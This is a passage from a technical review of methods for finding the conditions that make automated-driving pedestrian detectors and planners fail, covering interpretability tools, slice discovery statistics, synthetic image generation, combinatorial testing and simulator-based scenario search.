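The directions have no names, so somebody must look at the images in which each is strongest to interpret it. Lee and colleagues point out that this step is still manual and that some directions may have no meaning a person can recognise. For their detector experiments, Mikriukov and colleagues looked through 30 patterns that a similar method had extracted from YOLOv5 and kept three, for heads, torsos and legs. Some of the 30 patterns had appeared in more than one layer.

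Concept relevance propagation helps with this step by splitting an attribution map into one map per neuron or concept. An ordinary map may mark a patch beside the pedestrian, while the separate maps can show which pattern the network detected there. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (Dreyer, 2023) applies the technique to detectors to find cases where they rely on an object's surroundings.

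*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the naming. SemanticLens collects the image regions that most activate each neuron and passes them through a second network, trained on pictures and text, that measures how well an image fits a phrase. It then gives each neuron the best-fitting label from a list the user supplies. If no label fits better than an empty phrase, the neuron stays unnamed and a person inspects it.

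The most informative neurons were those that matched nothing on the original list of labels. Dreyer and colleagues examined the neurons that contributed to the class "ox" in a network that classifies everyday photographs. By looking at the neurons' images, they found that some of the unlabelled ones represented palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appeared in the training pictures of oxen. This is the best evidence among these methods that unsupervised analysis can find an unlisted factor, although the network was an image classifier and the factors supported the output instead of suppressing it.

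Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that contained the unwanted concepts but no ox. The "ox" score was almost always clearly lower than for real oxen when a picture contained just one of these concepts (a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart). With all three, "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers in more than half of the pictures. Testing each concept separately would have missed most of this effect.

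### Separating mixed patterns

Single neurons are often hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more properties than a layer has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network meant to separate these combinations. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero, then reconstructs the activations from that list. In a common version, the features are z = TopK(ReLU(W(a − b) + c)), where a is the activations and training sets the weights W and the offsets b and c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for patterns of success and failure in 500 runs of robot-control models, uses 2,048 features and allows 64 to be active at once.

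Suppose two neurons represent darkness as (1, 0), rain as (0, 1) and a wet road as (0.7, 0.7). The activation (1.4, 1.4) could then mean two units of wet road, or 1.4 units of darkness together with 1.4 units of rain. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would represent this activation as a wet road. If the picture showed rain in the dark, the engineer would get one wrong condition instead of the correct combination of two.

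*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders mainly to discover unknown concepts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the feature and observing the output.

Work on driving has so far concentrated on end-to-end planners, which turn camera images into a planned path without a separate detector. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the planner scores its possible paths. They name each feature by looking at the scenes where it is most active. To measure a feature's influence, they replace its value with its dataset average and record how much the scores for collision avoidance, traffic lights and other goals change. They report that suppressing features linked to errors made the planner better at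 avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area, without retraining.

This is stronger evidence of influence than a difference between failing and passing scenes, because they changed the features themselves. But the evidence concerns the planner's internals, so a developer who suppresses a harmful feature may still not know which conditions on the road activate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes it as unclear whether sparse autoencoders reveal useful structure in planners that contain no language model.

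When Motzkus and Bernhard compare autoencoders, they also deduct points if the features make it easy to tell which drive a scene came from. A search for triggering conditions needs a similar precaution. If most of the missed pedestrians come from one rainy drive, a feature for a building on that street could rank above the feature for rain. Testing the ranking on drives not used to produce it would expose such a feature.

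### Explaining why a robot arm failed

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that compares failing and successful runs in full. The paper studies a different task, however, in which models control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions.

MIND starts with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". It names a sparse feature after a concept only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and the name must also hold in runs not used to choose it. It then trains a monitor to distinguish failing from successful runs by how often, and for how long, each named feature is active. The monitor's alarm score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so it splits exactly into separate contributions. The contribution of measurement j is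 w_j × (z_j − m_j), where w_j is its weight, z_j its current value and m_j its average in successful runs. Ranking these contributions shows which concepts set off the alarm.

The monitor detected failures well. For one model, it scored 0.991 out of 1 at separating failing runs from successful ones. A monitor that used all the activations scored about the same (0.988). The explanations were much weaker. For the model OpenVLA, MIND identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. On a physical robot, it was right in 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited list of concepts.

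The list contained positions, grasps and movements of the robot, but no circumstances that might have caused a failure. In some of the simulations, the researchers moved and rotated objects until 30% of the attempts failed. Those changes correspond to triggering conditions, but MIND could identify only their consequences, such as a gripper that closed too early. This is like attributing a car's late braking to a missing pedestrian bounding box without explaining why the box was missing.

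MIND also shows that a feature's association with a condition does not establish how the feature affects the model's output. In OpenVLA, forcing a feature to a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In another model, π0.5, features moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Amplifying the feature for movement in one direction lowered the share of such movements from 36% to 6%. Similarly, a detector feature that is active in scenes with glare might raise the "person" score, rather than lower it, when amplified.

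Developers could combine these methods for a pedestrian detector, but each comes from a different setting. Mikriukov and colleagues measured stable concept vectors in detectors, Ahmed and colleagues ranked the differences between failing and successful robot runs, and Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed error-related features in driving planners. None of the three studies traced a detector's misses to a named condition on the road.

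### When there is no direction to find

Unsupervised analysis can find only what the network represents. If a detector's activations are the same for electric scooter riders and pedestrians, no direction separates the two groups, so neither factorisation nor a sparse autoencoder can produce a concept for scooters, even if scooters cause most of the misses. Supervised analysis could at least reveal the gap, because a linear classifier on those activations would fail to separate riders from pedestrians. SemanticLens revealed a similar gap when it found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Both checks require someone to think of the missing concept first.

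A model can have a direction for a concept that was never one of its labels. Kim and colleagues found that image classifiers were sensitive to concepts of gender and race, which were not among the classes they had learned to recognise. A detector that has never seen an electric scooter might still respond to its wheels and handlebar, and a new combination of those features could stand out among the objects it misses.

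Distance is a more common reason for a representation to disappear. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ in a single property, such as whether an object is present. A linear classifier's ability to tell the two images' activations apart declined rapidly as the object got farther away. The paper distinguishes failures in which the visual information never reaches the model's last layer from those in which it does but the model still answers wrongly. Concept analysis of that layer can explain only the second kind. For the first, an engineer could look for the concept in earlier layers to find where it was lost.

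A second network may represent information that the detector does not. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of a general vision model trained on much broader data. A large angle between the two sets of features signals that the detector may have missed a person or another safety-critical object. The alarm can flag images for closer study without anyone having defined a concept first, but it doesn't identify a condition.

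An engineer could then look for concepts in the general model instead of the detector. These concepts describe the image, so the engineer would still have to show that they affect the detector.

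## What can be found by labelling the data and comparing error rates?

An engineer can also look for candidate conditions without examining the detector. If every pedestrian in the test data has labels such as "night" or "dark clothing", software can calculate the miss rate for each label and combination of labels, then list those with the highest rates. This search for slices of the data with high error rates is called *slice discovery*. Unlike an attribution map, it produces a readable condition and its error rate.

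Few datasets have enough labels, so some methods group the images first and name the groups afterwards, as SAFE does with an engineer's help. *VISLIX* clusters a detector's missed objects and false detections by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image. A language model then condenses the explanations of individual errors into one explanation per cluster.

Other methods choose the dimensions in advance, such as light or clothing colour, label every image along them, and search the combinations for high error rates. Every slice has a name from the start, but the search can only combine dimensions on the list.

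### Dark clothing at night

Suppose a detector misses 400 of 10,000 pedestrians. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| | Dark clothing | Other clothing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 36 of 200 (18%) | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Day | 64 of 1,800 (3.6%) | 276 of 7,200 (3.8%) | 340 of 9,000 (3.8%) |
| All | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 300 of 8,000 (3.8%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |

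The miss rates at night (6%) and for dark clothing (5%) are slightly above the average of 4%. The whole increase comes from the 200 pedestrians who wear dark clothing at night. Without them, both rates are below average. An engineer who checked one factor at a time would underestimate how often the system misses these pedestrians.

The approximate 95% confidence interval for a miss rate p among n pedestrians is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a miss rate of 18% among 200 pedestrians, this gives 18% ± 5.3 points, or 12.7% to 23.3%, well above 4%. Four misses among 22 pedestrians would also be 18%, but this is much weaker evidence, because a slice of 22 would show four or more misses about 1% of the time even if the true rate were 4%.

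That matters when software tests thousands of slices. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran *HiBug2* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to write the labels, and counted 3,666 slices. If each slice had 22 pedestrians and no real effect, nearly 40 would reach 18% by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 183 would count as findings.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.0014%. The 36 misses among 200 pedestrians are still well below this threshold, because chance would produce such a result less than once in a billion times. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most i/m × 5%, where i is its rank, and accepts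 that slice and all those before it. Even when the effect is real, the miss rate measured in the top slice tends to be too high, because the search picked that slice for its high rate, so new recordings give a fairer estimate.

### Searching along the dimensions of the ODD

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, take their dimensions from published descriptions of pedestrians for automotive ODDs. Their algorithm, developed at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, works as follows:

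1. Crop each pedestrian out of the test images and record whether the model under test found them. Leave out very small pedestrians, whose labels would be unreliable.
2. Label each crop with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. CLIP compares the crop with competing phrases for each dimension, such as dark or bright clothing, and picks the one that fits best. It needs no training for this task, which is why researchers call the labels "zero-shot".
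3. Have a person check 60 crops for each label to estimate how often CLIP is right.
4. Use SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables, to examine every single label and every pair. Drop slices that contain less than 1% of the data or, in most of the experiments, have less than 1.5 times the average error rate.
5. Score the remaining slices and rank them.

A slice's score is 0.95 × (e_S − e)/e − 0.05 × (N − n)/n, where e_S is the slice's error rate, e is the overall error rate, n is the number of samples in the slice and N is the total number of samples. In the invented example, dark clothing at night scores 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.88. Dark clothing alone scores 0.04 and night alone scores 0.03, so the combination ranks first.

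The second term penalises small slices. If only 100 pedestrians had worn dark clothing at night, the same 18% miss rate would have scored −1.6, and the rate would have to reach about 25% to score above zero. The penalty guards against chance findings, but it also ranks rare conditions lower, and developers are less likely to know about those already.

### Correcting for wrong labels

If some pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" are wearing something else, their lower miss rate hides part of the problem. The algorithm estimates the true rate as

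(m₁q₀ − m₀(1 − q₁)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1),

where m₁ and m₀ are the miss rates with and without the label, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of those two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. Suppose m₁ is 14%, m₀ is 4%, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.9. The corrected rate is then (0.126 − 0.008)/0.7, or 16.9%. As the labels get closer to guesswork, the divisor approaches zero, and the algorithm rejects the slice.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. For example, darkness could plausibly cause both to fail on the same pedestrian.

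They first tested the algorithm on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes/no properties. These allow 162 slices of one or two properties, of which about 30 were weak. With good labels, the search found nearly all the weak slices even without the correction. With bad labels, the uncorrected search found only a few. Merging its results with those of the corrected search recovered most of them but also produced some false alarms.

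The second test used 202,599 photographs of celebrities that people had already labelled. The image classifier under test should have classified every photograph as "person" and did so for 94.4% of them. It often failed when the person wore a hat. For women with hats, the error rate was 69% according to the human labels, 38% according to CLIP's and 61% after the correction. For people with hats and no beard, the correction raised the observed error rate from 33% to 69%, overshooting the true rate of 51%. The seven highest-ranked slices still included the six worst according to the human labels.

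### Weaknesses in public models

The algorithm was then run on three models with public datasets, two from road traffic and one from railways. The last column of the table shows how often the least reliable label in the top slice was correct when a person checked it.

| Model and dataset | Average error | Top slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% | 48% ("not blurry") |
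| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 55% ("dark skin") |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | young | 541 | 86.6% | 42% ("young") |

In all three top slices, one label was wrong about half the time. The five highest-ranked slices for BDD100k all include "not blurry", although there is no obvious reason for a detector to miss sharp pedestrians more often. CLIP was right 48% of the time for "not blurry" and 71% for "blurry", so the correction divides by 0.19 (0.48 + 0.71 − 1). With 60 crops checked, the 48% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, which alone could put the divisor anywhere between 0.06 and 0.32.

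The correction fails in the railway results. For young pedestrians with dark skin, the paper reports an error rate of 100%, but its reported excess over the average implies a rate of 110%. The correction apparently produced this impossible value, which was then capped at 100%.

Occlusion is the least surprising weakness in the table but also the most credible, because BDD100k includes occlusion labels and the algorithm didn't need CLIP for them. The result for dark skin would be serious if it were real, but nearly half of the pedestrians with that label did not have dark skin, and some of them may have been standing in shadow. Labelling these few slices more accurately would take little effort and would show whether the results are real.

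### Asking a model for the cause

Another method is to show a vision-language model a failure and ask it directly for the cause. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2025), from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto, uses GPT-4o in this way for end-to-end planners.

GPT-4o receives images from six cameras with the planned path drawn in. It attributes the collision to the foreground, the background or the weather and outputs a confidence score. If the score exceeds 0.8, it receives a second prompt to identify the specific cause. A generator then produces training videos of similar scenes.

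The three categories came from only 27 failures. Experts wrote ten explanations for each failure and voted for the best three. GPT-4o extracted keywords from these, an algorithm sorted the keywords into three clusters, and GPT-4o named the clusters.

Ma and colleagues checked the answers against the experts' explanations. GPT-4o chose the category that matched the experts' explanation in 91.85% of cases. Its descriptions were also closer in meaning to the experts' (a distance of 3.49) than those from a single prompt (4.72). However, the experts' explanations had also been used to define the categories, and GPT-4o and the experts could agree and both be wrong. The study didn't test the explanations by changing a scene, for example by removing the rain, and running the planner again.

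In one published example, a scene with rain, GPT-4o and the experts both attribute the failure partly to a slippery road. But a failure in this study means the planned path comes too close to the position of another road user or a barrier. The calculation doesn't include tyre grip, so a slippery road cannot have caused the failure. GPT-4o also named reduced visibility, which could have caused it.

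Retraining on the generated videos lowered the planner's collision rate on the public dataset nuScenes from 0.31% to 0.19%. Generated videos that were not tailored to the failures left it at 0.31%, so the descriptions were useful for choosing training scenes. A description could help even if it named the wrong cause, since a request for slippery roads also produces rain. The headline claim that the system corrected 62.5% of failures is doubtful, because failures in the paper's case study fell only from 22 to 14 over three rounds, and 62.5% matches the share the last round left unresolved (10 of 16).

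### Conditions that are not on the list

For known factors, slice discovery has clear advantages over attribution maps and concept vectors. It works for objects the detector missed, and it handles fog or darkness as easily as a local patch of glare, provided somebody labels them. It also compares failures with successes, which HUDD does not. However, it does not show what the network responded to. The errors in a slice such as "dark clothing at night" may be caused by another property, such as unlit roads.

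The algorithm's main weakness is that it can only find conditions described by its list of dimensions. The Fraunhofer dimensions for driving cover the pedestrian's age, gender, skin colour, clothing, size and occlusion, and whether the crop is blurry. None describes the sun or the road surface, and cropping removes most of both from the picture. The algorithm could therefore never identify low sun as a triggering condition, however many backlit pedestrians the detector missed.

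Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that methods that group images first could find more novel weaknesses. In their comparison on the celebrity photographs, the top slice from one such method, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, and its descriptions, such as "a photo of the vocalist person", were of little use. But another DOMINO slice contained people playing tennis, for whom the error rate was 17.6% compared with 5.6% overall. The Fraunhofer algorithm could not have reported this weakness because sport was not among its nine predefined dimensions.

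GH-ESD, developed at Apple, replaces fixed labels with phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some phrases from general knowledge and derives others from descriptions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each phrase, and the system keeps the phrases where a better fit goes with more frequent errors. One version of this test gave stable results under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

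On a benchmark with 21 kinds of detection error, GH-ESD produced 102 phrases. In an evaluation by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also proposed the phrases, 74% of them matched a real error slice, and together they covered 90% of the slices. For the 3,666 label combinations from *HiBug2*, the figures were 36% and 71%. Unlike separate labels such as "bicycle" and "occluded", phrases can express relations between objects.

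This is good evidence that the system can produce readable descriptions, but weak evidence that it can find unlisted factors. Three researchers defined the 21 kinds of error, and the benchmark replaces every other error with the correct answer, so it contains only errors they had thought of. The system also relied mostly on general knowledge. Of the ten examples it ranked highest for each slice, 62% were correct when it used only general-knowledge phrases, 21% when it used only phrases from the images, and 73% when it used both.

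### Conditions that are not in the data

A longer list doesn't help if the test images never show the condition. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that slice discovery depends on a fixed dataset with uneven coverage, which makes it hard to isolate the factor behind a failure. *HiBug2* tries to predict weak slices that the data don't contain. On 40 predicted slices, the detector YOLOv8 performed 64.6% worse than it did overall with the label-substitution method, and 18.0% worse with an instruction-based method.

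Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), researchers at Bosch and the University of Tübingen, generate the missing images instead. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, they cut a car out of a photograph, then change its colour, angle, size and background one at a time. They create 16 versions of each combination so that a single odd image doesn't count as a systematic error.

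The errors were often specific to one detector and a narrow range of conditions. The detector FCOS mistook a purple coupé for a suitcase in all 16 images, but recognised it in all 16 after a ten-degree rotation. A car that turns 90 degrees in four seconds turns ten degrees in less than half a second, so on the road such an error might last only a few frames.

Average error rates ranged from 7% for the largest YOLOv5 model to 59% for the smallest. Some of the errors may also come from the artificial images. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the images are not the cause, because the errors they highlight occur mainly in one detector while others recognise the same car.

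The first version could show only one car in the centre of the image, so no other vehicle could partly hide it. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) therefore places two cars on a road and generates nine images for each of 1,200 scenes. In one scene, the smallest YOLOv5 model gave a partly hidden car a 32% probability of being a car. When the other car covered slightly more of it, the probability fell to zero.

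## What does systematic scenario search find, and what does it miss?

Boreiko and colleagues decided in advance which properties of a car to vary, then generated images for the combinations. Scenario search does the same for whole traffic situations, and the simulator also shows whether the vehicle brakes in time. Experts list the factors to vary. Developers then use combinatorial testing to choose which combinations to run, or an optimisation algorithm to search for combinations that cause failures.

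### Working through a list

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) builds an expert list of triggering conditions from Annex C of ISO 21448 and a BSI taxonomy, then applies it to a robot vehicle with four LiDAR sensors and an emergency brake. The list narrows from broad categories to single conditions, for example from environmental conditions to weather, then snow, then heavy snow.

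The analysis starts with a dry, straight road in clear weather and a stationary object ahead. At 50 km/h, its formula requires the robot to start braking 40 metres before the object. The analysis then adds one condition at a time, using discussions with developers to assess how it would affect the sensors, the software that finds objects in the LiDAR points, the decision to brake and the brakes themselves. Heavy snow may shorten the LiDAR's range so much that the robot detects the object too late. In heavy fog, with visibility below 200 metres, the software may mistake fog particles for objects and brake unnecessarily. Heavy rain makes the road slippery. If it reduced the braking deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², the same formula would require 57 metres.

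These entries are experts' judgements, and none would surprise a LiDAR engineer, so the list mainly helps people remember known conditions. Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to identify what causes a hazard, but misses hazards that need two conditions. The rain entry includes a slippery road, which is not a triggering condition by Czarnecki and Kuwajima's criterion because it doesn't change the sensors' input.

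An ontology is a machine-readable list of entries and the relationships between them. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) links triggering conditions to an ontology of driving scenarios. When a tester selects a condition, the tool adds its consequences, such as limited visibility or reduced friction, to the test cases. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, adds functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres to the ontology. Its tool generates triggering conditions from these links. For example, if an ontology recorded that a detector often misses backlit people, such a tool could propose low sun, tunnel exits and oncoming headlights together. Wan's published summary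 gives no measurements, so it offers no evidence that the tool proposes conditions an expert would have missed.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics combine a six-layer description of the ODD with 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes or turning left across traffic. For each behaviour, they list the objects the vehicle must detect, which helps testers decide which missed detections matter. They call the taxonomy illustrative and incomplete.

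### What pairwise testing gives up

Ten factors with five values each make 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every two values of different factors occur together in at least one test. The ten factors form 45 pairs with 25 value pairs each, which makes 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 value pairs. If no value pair occurred twice, 25 tests would be enough, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable and the real number is a few dozen. A set of tests that covers every combination of values for any t factors is a *covering array* of strength t.

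| Factors taken together | Value combinations to cover | Lower limit on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it doesn't guarantee coverage of larger combinations. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the person wears dark clothing. These three factors have 125 combinations of values, and each test covers one, so a pairwise set of 40 tests covers at most 32% of them. The set will include each pairing of low sun, wet road and dark clothing, but quite possibly never all three together.

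*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for neural-network detectors. Like *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), it cites empirical studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures. That figure comes from conventional software, where a failure often needs only a few conditions in the code to be true at once. A detector's score can depend a little on all ten factors, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for learned perception until somebody measures it. Both papers describe covering arrays as a supplement to other techniques such as random testing.

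One test per combination is also too few for a detector. If it misses 18% of the pedestrians in some combination, it will probably detect the pedestrian in a single test image. A tester needs 16 independent images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

Continuous factors cause another gap. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first reduce such a factor to a finite set of values. If they set the sun's elevation to 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and glare reaches the lens only between 5 and 15 degrees, they can cover every pair and never test the hazard. The paper defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a set, so coverage would still be 100%. Valid combinations are those that remain after constraints exclude the impossible ones, which leaves 34 of 36 in a small example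 in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

Testers can shorten the list of factors before combining them. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a lane-detection study that identified the key factors and then covered their combinations. Shortening the list makes the work manageable, but it drops the factors that experts consider unimportant, and a surprising trigger is likely to be among those. A factor that was never on the list, such as the electric scooter, remains untested even if testers run all 9,765,625 combinations.

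### Rules about the scene instead of the pixels

Testing a list produces a table of passes and failures, and somebody still has to work out what the failures have in common. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automate this step for a car detector. (The first author is Edward Kim, not the Kim who introduced TCAV.) The method predates SEDE, which learns similar rules for images of drivers, and works as follows:

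1. Describe a family of scenes in SCENIC, a programming language for this purpose. One program places a car on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres away and turned by up to 90 degrees, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00.
2. Draw random scenes from the program and render them with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Record the weather, the time, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car.
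3. Run the detector, SqueezeDet, and label each image correct or incorrect.
4. Give the recorded properties and the labels, but not the images, to an algorithm that learns rules. One option is a decision tree. The other, called *anchors*, starts from a single scene and looks for properties that are enough to produce the same result.
5. Add the best rule to the program, generate 500 new images and measure the error rate again.

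Kim and colleagues did this for four scenarios, with 950 images for learning and 950 for testing in each. The table shows the rules that raised the error rate most.

| Scenario | Errors before | Errors under the rule | What the rule specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car standing across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | closer than 8.84 m, one car model, a limit on position |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" |
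| Three cars merging, sun rising ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's heading and another's colour |
| Car cutting in, another crossing the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | three car models, limits on the colours of two cars |

The first rule explains the errors in terms of distance and car model, which an engineer can check on a road. An attribution map for a missed car might highlight its doors, but an engineer would have to compare many maps to notice that the missed cars were close. The rule is also surprising, because a nearby car should be easier to detect. For the same scenario, Kim and colleagues found that 89.4% of detections were correct when the car was more than about 11 metres away, compared with 65.3% overall.

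The third scenario resembles the low-sun example. The rule gives an hour, and the engineer has to infer the glare from it. That was easy here because the researchers had chosen a place where the sun rises in front of the camera. The 83.4% applies to all the limits together, so it doesn't show how much the hour contributes.

The fourth rule is too specific to be much use as a triggering condition. If the program picks each car evenly from the 14 available models, the rule's three models occur together in one scene out of 2,744. The 950 training scenes would then contain fewer than one such scene on average, so the rule probably came from a single failure. Its 57.3% error rate on new images is still a real increase, but the rule accounts for almost none of the scenario's errors. More generally, the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, and some matched none of the failures.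 The paper lists the fourth rule as covering 87% of the possible scenes, which is hard to reconcile with three fixed car models.

Images labeled correct can also contain missed objects, because the label only requires an F1 score above 0.8. If the detector finds three of four cars and makes no false detections, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the image counts as correct even though the missed car could be the one that matters for a SOTIF analysis.

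Kim and colleagues also tested whether information from inside the detector would improve the rules. They looked for patterns of active neurons that accompany correct or incorrect results, and used these to sort the images into finer groups before learning the rules. This improved the rules for correct detections in most cases but mostly worsened the rules for errors. With anchors, the error rate under the best rule fell from 87.2% to 67.4% in the first scenario and from 83.4% to 36.5% in the third, where it was slightly below the rate with no rule. The researchers attribute the decline to the weak link between the neuron patterns and the errors. The experiment is small and the detector is old, but it compares searches with and without information from inside the network on the same failures, and the search that used only scene properties did better.

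### Steering the simulator towards failure

Random testing spends most of the simulator's time on situations the vehicle handles well. An optimisation algorithm scores each run by how close it came to failure, slightly changes the scenarios that came closest and runs them again. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian with 4 metres to spare. If a lower sun reduces the gap to 2.5 metres, the algorithm keeps the change and tries an even lower sun, or adds a wet road. The failures it finds depend on the score, and a search scored on the gap between car and pedestrian will find planning mistakes as readily as missed detections.

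DriveFuzz, a tool of this kind, repeatedly changes scenarios and runs them with the driving software Autoware in the simulator CARLA. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, of which 169 produced at least one failure. The vehicle ran a red light in 150 of these, left its lane in 76, had a collision in 23 and got stuck in 10. The failure labels describe what the vehicle did, but not whether perception caused it.

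Bug2Scenario varies the scenario of a failure found by DriveFuzz in ways meant to preserve the cause. A language model generates a possible explanation from the record of the run, for example that another vehicle blocked the route and the car did not slow down. It then suggests ways to change the weather, the route or the other road users without removing this conflict. Fixed rules turn the suggestions into scenarios that the simulator can run, and people compare the resulting videos and logs with the original failure. If a variant still fails in the same way, the changed detail was not needed for the failure. Variants that no longer fail help locate the limits of the triggering condition.

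Cao and colleagues tested this on 30 failures with six language models. The cause clearly survived in 65 of 180 variants, compared with 53 of 180 when the models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.104). With partial matches included, the counts were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011), but that p-value is probably too low because the test treats the 180 pairs of variants as independent, although each original failure produced six of them. The abstract's claim that the method produces "reliable" test scenarios is overstated, since nearly two thirds of the variants did not clearly keep the cause.

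Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to steer the search. One model writes scenarios, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs each revised scenario 50 times. If the system under test succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or completes less than 75% of its task on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of scenario. The framework flags any scenario that breaks a safety limit as area 3 of ISO 21448 (unknown and hazardous).

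Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot with a seven-beam distance sensor. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the framework and 512 with each of two random methods. The robot completed about four out of five runs in the random scenarios, but it completed fewer and had more collisions in the framework's scenarios.

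The language models' scenarios were also more crowded, so it is unclear whether they found subtler weaknesses. The models usually placed the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random methods placed either one to ten or five to ten obstacles, and one to twenty tiles. A random method that always used the maximum would have been a fairer comparison.

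Hodge and colleagues name the triggering conditions by looking for common themes in the scenario descriptions. The two worst scenarios share "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point", and led to 89 and 144 collisions in 50 runs each. But a language model writes these descriptions, and they cover the intended scenario, which may not match the actual one. One of the two descriptions also includes the claim that fewer obstacles near the start ensure a clear path, so the cluster is still only a candidate triggering condition.

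Neither system searched for failures of a camera or LiDAR detector. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* lists searches that do, including adversarial images against the combined sensors of the driving software Apollo and attacks that exploit occlusion to fool LiDAR detectors. These searches look for inputs an attacker could create. They can expose a functional insufficiency, but an artificial pattern of pixels is not a condition a driver meets on the road.

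### Rendered glare and real glare

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly while changing one condition, and it records every pedestrian's position, so nobody has to label missed objects by hand. It also shows whether a miss affects safety. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts errors directly into simulated driving, for example by shifting the perceived position of another vehicle, and calculates the speed of any resulting collision. This method needs no rendered images and shows which errors the vehicle can tolerate, but not which conditions cause them.

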